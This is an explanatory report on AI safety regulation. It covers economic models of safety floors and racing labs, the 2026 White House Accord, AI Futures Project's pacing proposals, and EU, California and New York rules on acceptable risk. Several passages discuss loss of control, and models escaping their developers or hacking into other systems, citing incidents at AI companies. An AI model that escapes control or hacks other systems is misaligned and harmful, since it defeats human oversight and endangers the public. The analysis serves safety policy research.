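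In a passage posted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard makes a serious case against regulating model developers. He argues that the creator of a model, like the creator of a web browser or word processor, cannot prevent every harmful use. If the law held creators responsible for those uses, he says, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

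This is a strong argument against making developers responsible for everything their customers do, but a minimum safety requirement for the developer's own work demands much less. A developer can test its system for known weaknesses without foreseeing every use. Howard's concern about small developers still matters, and the model can't address it because it includes only one developer, which never faces a new competitor.

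### A market in which weak rules do nothing

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a similar supply chain but finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety work to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation.

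Both kinds of safety work consist mainly of collecting data and training the model on it. If the provider collects *n* examples and a firm collects *k*, the firm's safety level is *k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less suited to the firm's task than the firm's own data. Accidents become rarer as the safety level rises, but each improvement helps less than the one before.

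In an example with invented numbers, a firm's accident costs are 100 divided by its safety level, each unit of safety it adds costs 1, and the provider has already contributed 4 units. The firm minimizes its total costs by adding 6 units, for a safety level of 10. If the provider contributed only 2, the firm would add 8 and still reach 10.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about safety work and payment. Tsoy's firms aim for a certain level of safety and fill any gap the provider leaves, so a rule requiring a level of 8 gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to them. Laufer's specialist adds the same amount of safety to any system it receives, and does more only if the law requires it. Tsoy's provider gets a share of what each firm gains by using the model, so leaving firms more work reduces its fees. Laufer's developer gets a share of revenue, which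 doesn't fall when the specialist's costs rise.

To predict whether a weak rule will backfire, a regulator would therefore need to know whether downstream firms make up for a less safe model without being told to. Neither paper offers evidence on this.

Stricter downstream rules raise safety in Tsoy's model, but they can also drive firms away. In the example, suppose that using the AI model saves a firm 20 before it pays for accidents, safety work or access.

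| Required safety level | Firm's own safety work | Accident costs | What the firm gains, before the access fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 11 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 16 | 5 | −1 |

Once the required level passes about 18.6, the firm is better off without the model, even if access is free. The provider might leave the market at a lower level, because the fees must also cover what it spent on safety.

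In this model, a rule for the provider never lowers final safety, but a modest rule doesn't raise it either. If the law made the provider contribute 7 instead of 4, the firm would cut its own contribution from 6 to 3, and final safety would stay at 10. The rule could still be useful, because the provider does the work once for every firm. Without a rule, the provider may do too little, since it receives only part of the value that its safety work creates for the firms.

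Tsoy also considers less direct measures, such as higher fines for accidents. These make firms do more safety work but take more money from them than a floor does. To push the firm in the example from 10 to 11, fines would have to raise its accident costs by 21%, which would cut its gain from 4 to 2. A floor of 11 would leave it with 3.9. The firm would pay the difference in fines, which the government could spend on something else, but the firm would be closer to giving up the model.

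Subsidies raise safety without reducing profits, at the taxpayer's expense, but they have to go to the right party. If the firms already do some safety work, subsidising them raises the final level of safety, even though the provider may respond by doing less. If the provider does so much safety work that the firms do none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

### If buyers can't see safety

Both papers assume that the market rewards safety. In Laufer's paper, customers pay more for safer products, while in Tsoy's, firms lose money when accidents happen. But a customer such as a hospital is unlikely to notice that a product has inherited a security weakness from its underlying AI model.

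If buyers value only part of the safety they receive, they pay a fraction *r* of the original price for each unit of safety. In Laufer's safety-only equations, safety without a rule is then *r*/2, and a floor between 3*r*/8 and *r*/2 makes the product less safe.

| Share of the original price that buyers pay for safety | Safety with no rule | Floors on the specialist that backfire |
|---|---|---|
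| 100% | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 0% | 0 | None |

The less buyers pay for safety, the less likely a rule is to backfire, but products are also much less safe without one. If buyers pay nothing for safety, any minimum requirement the firms can afford to meet is an improvement, provided that performance still earns them enough to stay in the market. A regulator should therefore worry most about backfiring where customers already demand a good deal of safety. Where customers can't judge safety, the bigger concern is having no rule.

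Tsoy's firms would also do less if they didn't bear the cost of accidents. If three quarters of those costs went unnoticed, the firm in the example would aim for a level of 5 instead of 10. It would then add only 1 unit of work to the provider's 4, and a required level of 8 would be strong enough to matter.

Both models also treat the two firms' work as interchangeable. In practice, a specialist may be unable to fix a weakness in the underlying AI model, however much it spends. It may also undo some of the developer's work, because adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the specialist in their model can't make a system less safe.

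### If the harm falls on third parties

As in the race model, the firms' profits do not include harm to outsiders. Suppose each unit of safety in Laufer's example reduces the harm to outsiders by *h*. If the firms share the work equally, the best level of safety for society is 1 + *h*, while the firms' combined profit is still highest at 1.

The firms and the public would then want different rules. When *h* is 0.5, the best level is 1.5, but the firms earn no more at that level than they would without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the benefits of mutual commitment might explain why some companies call for regulation. If so, those companies have a reason to ask for a floor of 1 and resist anything higher, and a regulator who took their support as evidence that the floor was right would set it too low.

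Third-party harm can also make it better for society if firms stop using a model. In Tsoy's example, a firm with a safety level of 10 gains 4 after accident costs of 10. If outsiders also lose 10, society is 6 worse off, leaving aside any benefit to customers. Even at the best possible safety level, society would lose about 4. A rule strict enough to make firms give up the model would then be correct, although it would look like over-regulation to anyone who counted only profits and adoption.

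Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up profits and what customers gain from buying, but leaves out direct harm from accidents. By that measure, competing firms can do too much safety work, since each gains partly by taking business from its rivals. That conclusion might not hold if accidents hurt many people besides customers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday failures that more training data can reduce.

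### Choosing whom to bind

Neither paper measures the effect of an existing law. Fast Company Middle East's article makes this point about Laufer's model and adds that the model can't show whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. The EU AI Act places duties on both model providers and the companies that build on their models, so it differs from the one-sided rule that backfires in Laufer's model. However, a law that covers both groups can still set too weak a requirement for one of them.

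A very low safety minimum for the developer would not be enough. In Laufer's example, a minimum of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the finished product still backfires, because the developer cuts its safety work from 0.25 to 0.1 and the specialist brings the product only up to 0.45. To rule out backfiring entirely, the developer's minimum has to be at least 0.25, the amount it would do anyway. A minimum of 0.25 requires no extra work from the developer at first and only prevents it from doing less later.

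The same safety floor can make a product safer or less safe, depending on how much buyers pay for safety. A floor of 0.45 on the specialist raises safety from 0.4 to 0.45 if buyers pay 80% of the original price for safety, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45 if they pay the full price. A regulator who doesn't know which case applies could add a floor of 0.25 for the developer. Safety would then be 0.45 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the two floors together would either raise safety or leave it unchanged.

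Weak enforcement would make a one-sided rule more dangerous. If the developer stopped its safety work because it expected the specialist to reach 0.4, but the specialist evaded the rule and added only 0.25, the product would be half as safe as it was with no rule. Even with perfect enforcement, inspectors who tested only finished products would find that they all met the 0.4 standard, and could not know that products had reached 0.5 before the rule.

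## A 2026 model of racing laboratories and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relies on inspections, as many safety laws do, but it is voluntary and sets no standard for the inspectors to apply. In November the economist Li Gan used a model of racing AI laboratories to work out whether the accord would slow them down.

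### What the companies signed

The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
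2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking follows the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier, and a similar one at Meta.

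The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

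The accord also does not address how fast companies may develop AI or how much risk they may take. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass the audit and still take a risk that most people would reject.

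### How a laboratory decides whether to wait a month

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

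A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. Each month by which a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by *e*<sup>κ</sup>. With κ at 0.075, a lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together.

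Slower research gives safety researchers more time to make the later, more dangerous stages safer. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. The value of a month, *V*, is how much *H* falls for each month that all the labs add to the takeoff period. At racing speed, *V* is about 8.3%, so an extra month would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

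Now suppose that one of *N* labs considers taking a month longer while its rivals keep to their pace:

1. The hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because the other labs are as dangerous as before.
2. The lab has to wait longer for its earnings. This costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
3. Its chance of the prize falls, from 33.3% to about 31.7% with three labs. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to earn, this costs the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected payoff. With π at one half, the cost is 2.5%.

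The lab gains by waiting only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

For three labs, this is (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

The first term, *Nr*, is larger than *r* because a lab that waits bears the full burden of waiting but ignores the protection it gives its rivals. The second term is the value of the prize that a lab would lose to its rivals by waiting. The industry as a whole doesn't lose this value, since one of the labs wins the prize however fast they go.

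A common rule binds every lab, so they all slow down together. The hazard then falls by the full *V*, no lab's chance of the prize changes, and the labs lose only *r*. Another month is worth it to them whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than for a racing lab. The threshold for a racing lab rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% with two to 10.6% with four.

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, calculated *V* at that speed, and then chose κ so that the hurdle would match. The 8.3% therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to tempt labs to explain a race that fast. It does not measure how strongly the prize tempts real companies.

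### Racing, slowing together and slowing alone

The next table gives the main results.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
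| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts research. The labs finish in 69 months only because the model assumes their computing power doubles every six months, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over that period. If computing power did not grow, they would need more than 70 years at the same share of research. Labs that did almost no research might well buy fewer chips, so the 69-month estimate is one of the least reliable figures in the paper.

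The model's formulas imply that the common rule would more than triple each lab's expected payoff, because the labs would be far more likely to survive to collect the prize. But no lab can achieve this alone. If one lab slows its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals and has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles.

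Rivals might not slow down. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up when one lab slowed slightly. If all three labs promised to keep to the slow pace, the promise would not hold either, because at that pace another month of delay removes only 0.25% of hazard, and each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since labs choose their speed freely and the accord doesn't change what they gain from going faster. The model has no board committee that might stop a training run after a bad audit. Companies have sometimes paused after incidents, so such a committee could matter, but the accord has no rule for when it should step in.

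The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, although the accord doesn't require labs to spend any particular share of their computing power on safety. If every lab had to spend 25% instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan presents this as a limit on what audits can do, but the reduction is slightly bigger than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research.

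Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If labs learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66%. Across this and the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so there is some risk compensation but most of the gain remains.

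### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% probability of catastrophe is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group says it gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about them.

The model's figure for the benefit of delay comes largely from the same example. AI Futures Project supposes that good regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how much safety research achieves. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only mean more months with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

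Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed.

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Racing lab's hurdle for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 7 |
| Part of the risk gap that closes if speed stops affecting the prize | 91% | 69% |

A common rule still helps, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The race for the prize also explains less of the gap. The other cause is that each lab ignores the danger to its rivals. The last row gives a high estimate of the race's share, because the share depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the race's share is 65% at the higher risk and 44% at the lower one.

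If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and indifference to rivals would be enough to make labs spend half of their computing power on research, even without the prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk below that, at 5% to 10%. A common rule would still slow the labs somewhat at those levels. But the value of a month shrinks in proportion to the hazard, and extending Gan's figures suggests that below a risk of about 4%, the labs would gain nothing by agreeing to go slower than half speed on research. A rule that made them go slower would then be over-regulation by the model's measure.

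### Benefits the model leaves out

The common rule in the model maximises the labs' combined payoff. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the paper does not show that the 69-month path is best for society. Customers would wait more than four years longer for any benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, but the people who would suffer in a catastrophe might want even more caution than the labs do.

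Gan's figures can still show how harmful a delay would have to be to justify a given speed. The next table, adapted for this text, replaces the labs' discount rate with society's own estimate of the value lost to a month's delay, as a share of the total value of a safe outcome.

| Cost to society of a month's delay | Best length of takeoff period | Risk at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
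| 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |

Society should want racing speed only if a month's delay would destroy 8.25% of that value, or about 63% over a year. It is hard to think of a benefit that would lose value so quickly. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a loss of about 18% a year would be enough to justify racing. Someone who expected AI to save many lives soon, and who gave little weight to later generations, might accept that figure. So the case for a much slower pace is strong at the higher risk, but reasonable people could dispute it at 25%.

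### A limit on risk set by outside assessors

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. AI Futures Project responded with four options for the United States:

1. The government could order a temporary halt to improving the most capable models. This would need little preparation.
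2. It could require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers, such as 70%, and another minimum on safety research, such as 25%.
3. It could forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. It could cap the risk that each company may create.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish nearly everything their safety computing produced. A company that secretly used that computing to improve its products would then be paying for research that its competitors could copy. Gan reaches a similar result for all research. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would have reasons to publish late or keep their best findings private.

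The fourth option, which AI Futures Project considers ideal, is a safety-case regime. A company would have to make a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that its work is safe enough to continue. Several independent organisations would have the same access to the company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require that average to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

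AI Futures Project bases that limit on how low the United States could push the risk by itself while staying ahead of China, not on weighing benefits against harms. It guesses about 40% in total and spreads this over the months and three companies. It acknowledges that the result is "enormously high" compared with aviation limits. A regulator who adopted this limit would be calling a risk acceptable because there seemed to be no practicable way to lower it, much as Britain's nuclear regulator may tolerate a site whose risk is above the regulator's upper limit.

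The monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer the takeoff lasts. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, roughly the length of a takeoff at full speed. But the regime is supposed to slow the takeoff, and if the takeoff lasted 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of almost 60%. To hold the total at 40%, a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed, or give each company a fixed amount of risk for the whole period.

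A risk limit is attractive because companies could meet it in whatever way cost them least. They could withdraw a model that had misbehaved, pay for closer monitoring, or choose a design that was less efficient but easier to understand. Limits on computing power give companies no incentive to do any of these things. These limits also provide most of their extra time early in the takeoff, but AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and could help most with safety research.

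However, inspectors can check a company's computer use much more easily than an estimate of existential risk. Companies would press the assessors to be lenient. A government could also use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone. Because the assessors would consider only the near future, companies would have little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results.

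### Two other models of when racing persists

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time, and find that restraint can sometimes sustain itself.

As described earlier, if the risk is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms are better off showing restraint when the yearly risk is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β is the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Racing forever remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds a second threshold, (1 − *g*)α. This threshold is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing still suffers the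 loss β, and gives up all its own growth, α, while it waits.

Suppose α is 15% a year, β is 5%, and safety research advances at half of top speed. Below a yearly risk of 5%, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Above 7.5%, a firm no longer gains by racing, even if the other races. Between these levels, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The more one firm's progress hurts the other, the wider this middle range becomes. If α were 30% and β 20%, it would run from 5% to 15%.

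A voluntary agreement could make a difference in the middle range, because it might persuade each firm that the other will hold back. Whether it lasts depends on how long firms can hide their progress. With the first set of figures, a yearly risk of 6% and a discount rate of 12%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint lasts even if firms can hide progress for almost seven years. If the risk is 5.2%, close to the lower threshold, the limit is about 14 months.

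Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could shorten this delay. The accord's auditors might do the same if rivals learned how far each company had progressed, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful about high risks. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI.

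An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody will build AGI whatever one firm does, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 80. The winner's expected payoff is 40 − 50, or −10. A firm that stays out expects to lose 50, while a firm that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to lose only 42. Each firm therefore does better by joining the race, even though all of them would prefer that nobody raced.

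The two models give different results for extreme danger because they differ on what one firm can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the race is crowded, so one firm's withdrawal removes little of the danger. Firms in that model also decide once and for all, so they cannot respond later to a rival. The first model is probably the better guide when there are two or three leading companies that can observe each other, and the second when many companies work in secret.

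Even in the second model, one firm's caution can help. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Judging by Gan's figures, this response might be modest. Bueno de Mesquita, like Laufer and colleagues, thinks companies may call for regulation partly because common limits would benefit them. This fits Gan's result that a common rule more than triples each lab's payoff.

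Limits on computing power do not always reduce the danger in this model. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when few firms compete, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when many compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for reducing the number of competitors, and for a cautious public project that competes with private firms.

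### Arguments against slowing down

Fewer competitors and slower development would benefit the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to protect these companies' profits. Competition law is a related obstacle. Gan cites lawyers who think even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among rivals to develop more slowly would restrict competition more directly. A speed limit imposed by the government would not require such an agreement, but it could still keep newcomers from catching up.

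Another objection is that it is too early. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid over-regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They also argue that some measures would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Their position is compatible with trying out audits and measurements today, but it does not settle who decides when the need has become clear. Even the members of AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now. They agree that it should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

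The most common objection is that a foreign rival would overtake a country that slowed down. AI Futures Project takes this seriously but thinks the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead.

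If that estimate is right, the most relevant of Gan's results is the one that limits the delay to a year, where the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47% rather than to 6%. On those assumptions, a national rule would still be worth having, but most of the benefit of a common rule depends on including foreign competitors. If the lead were only a few months, a national rule would help even less, and a government that slowed its own companies for longer than that could lose the lead while the overall danger stayed high.

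Racing may also do less for national security than its supporters expect. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their models against theft by a foreign state, so a faster race could give China the same systems soon afterwards. A slower pace with better security might leave the United States further ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous ability achieves little if competition forces the company to carry on.

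Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the view that AGI is an arms race and quotes him as an example of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find that this need not be so when the risk is high enough, because each side would then hold back if it could see the other doing the same. They think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer to negotiate than rules in the United States alone and to need much stronger checks, but thinks it could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year for the US rules.

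## What current laws and company policies treat as acceptable risk

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York largely let developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and rely on paperwork, inspections or publicity to keep them honest. None of these laws contains a limit like the 1% a month that AI Futures Project proposes. The White House Accord doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either.

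| Regime | Who decides what is acceptable | Is the limit a number? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The provider, though authorities can overrule it | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | The developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office | Not in the Code, but developers must set measurable tiers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, in a framework it has to publish | No, although both laws put numbers on the size of a catastrophe |
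| Company frameworks | The company | Rarely, since most use levels of ability |

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most others alone. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and the AI in products such as medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to:

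1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate how large they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse
3. take measures against them, starting with the design of the system
4. make sure that the remainder of each risk, and of all the risks together, is "judged to be acceptable"

The EU AI Act doesn't explain what makes a risk acceptable. Most providers certify their own systems, so in practice they are the first to judge this. A national authority can later disagree and order the provider to fix or withdraw the system.

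European standards bodies are writing technical standards for these duties, and the law will presume that a provider who follows the standards complies. The standards are unlikely to set the acceptable level of risk, because they have to cover everything from exam marking to leisure boats, and there is no agreed unit for measuring harms such as discrimination. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, also doubt that standards bodies should make such choices, because their members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights.

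### When to stop reducing a risk

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final law requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and omits both earlier phrases. Lawyers still disagree about whether a provider may take cost into account.

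The choice of test can greatly affect which precautions are required. The table shows whether three possible tests would require a precaution that reduces the expected harm from a system by €1 million. It uses a factor of ten, which is Britain's nuclear regulator's starting point for high risks.

| Cost of the precaution | As far as possible | As low as reasonably practicable | Simple cost-benefit test |
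|---|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| €3 million | Required | Required | Not required |
| €20 million | Required | Not required | Not required |

Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act's final text as the middle test. Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for not comparing a system's risks with its benefits. He argues that it over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others, but thinks it contains the tools to correct this.

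European medical device rules have already shown how firms respond when they must reduce risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers consider the cost of precautions. A revised version left no room for "economic considerations". Certification bodies then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and one trade publication advised companies to put the economic analysis in a separate document. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a very strict test may lead firms to hide their calculations instead of changing them.

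Manufacturers could still satisfy the test by showing that their precautions were "state of the art", which in practice came to mean something like good industry practice. That standard would be weak for AI, because competition affects what the industry considers good practice, and if the leading companies all became less cautious, the standard would become less strict too. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in early 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

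Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, weighted towards safety, that would consider both the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. For example, a surgical device that cuts tissue with an electric current would be safer at very low power but would no longer work. They suggest "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise. They were writing about the drafts, but the final wording allows their suggestion.

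All three tests determine when a provider can stop adding precautions. But a system can meet all three and still be too dangerous for the benefit it brings, so Article 9 requires a separate judgement about the remaining risk.

Article 9 therefore relies on providers to search hard for risks that are expensive to fix, and then to judge those risks as the public would. A provider competing closely with rivals has good reasons to do neither. But fear of a later investigation could make some providers too cautious. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, so a provider may expect an authority to condemn a decision that was sensible at the time.

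### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers of these models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

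The Code includes an explicit step for deciding whether risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, the developer defines measurable tiers, mostly based on what a model can do. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why. If a model's risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.

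A developer must also leave a safety margin between the measured risk and the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for three kinds of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may not have brought out everything it can do.
- Users may find a way around the safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often have no such margin. They also contrast AI with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

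The Code rests on the assumption that developers will set sensible tiers because they must defend them to a regulator, the AI Office. The Office can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so developers have a reason to take its questions seriously. However, two developers could give plausible reasons for quite different tiers. The one with looser tiers could move faster, which would press the other to loosen its own at the next revision.

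### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the act in 2025, but the final law closely follows California's. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

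| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Size of catastrophe covered | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
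| Acceptable level of risk | None stated | None stated |

Both laws are narrower than Article 9. They count a catastrophe only if it results from a single incident in which a model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes discrimination and other everyday harms, which are central to the European rules.

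The figure of 50 people in SB 53 sets a threshold for severity but not for likelihood. A developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% would have the same basic duty as one that put it at one in a million. Both would have to describe how they assess the risk and what they do about it.

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill gave no numerical threshold, so courts would have had to decide what the phrase meant. The final law dropped the ban. This makes courts less likely to block a useful model, but it also removes the only provision that would have let the state reject a developer's own view of acceptable risk.

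Both laws rely on developers to keep their promises once they are public and breaking them is illegal. SB 53 supports this by protecting employees who report dangers and by forbidding false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, because a company that promises less has fewer promises it could break.

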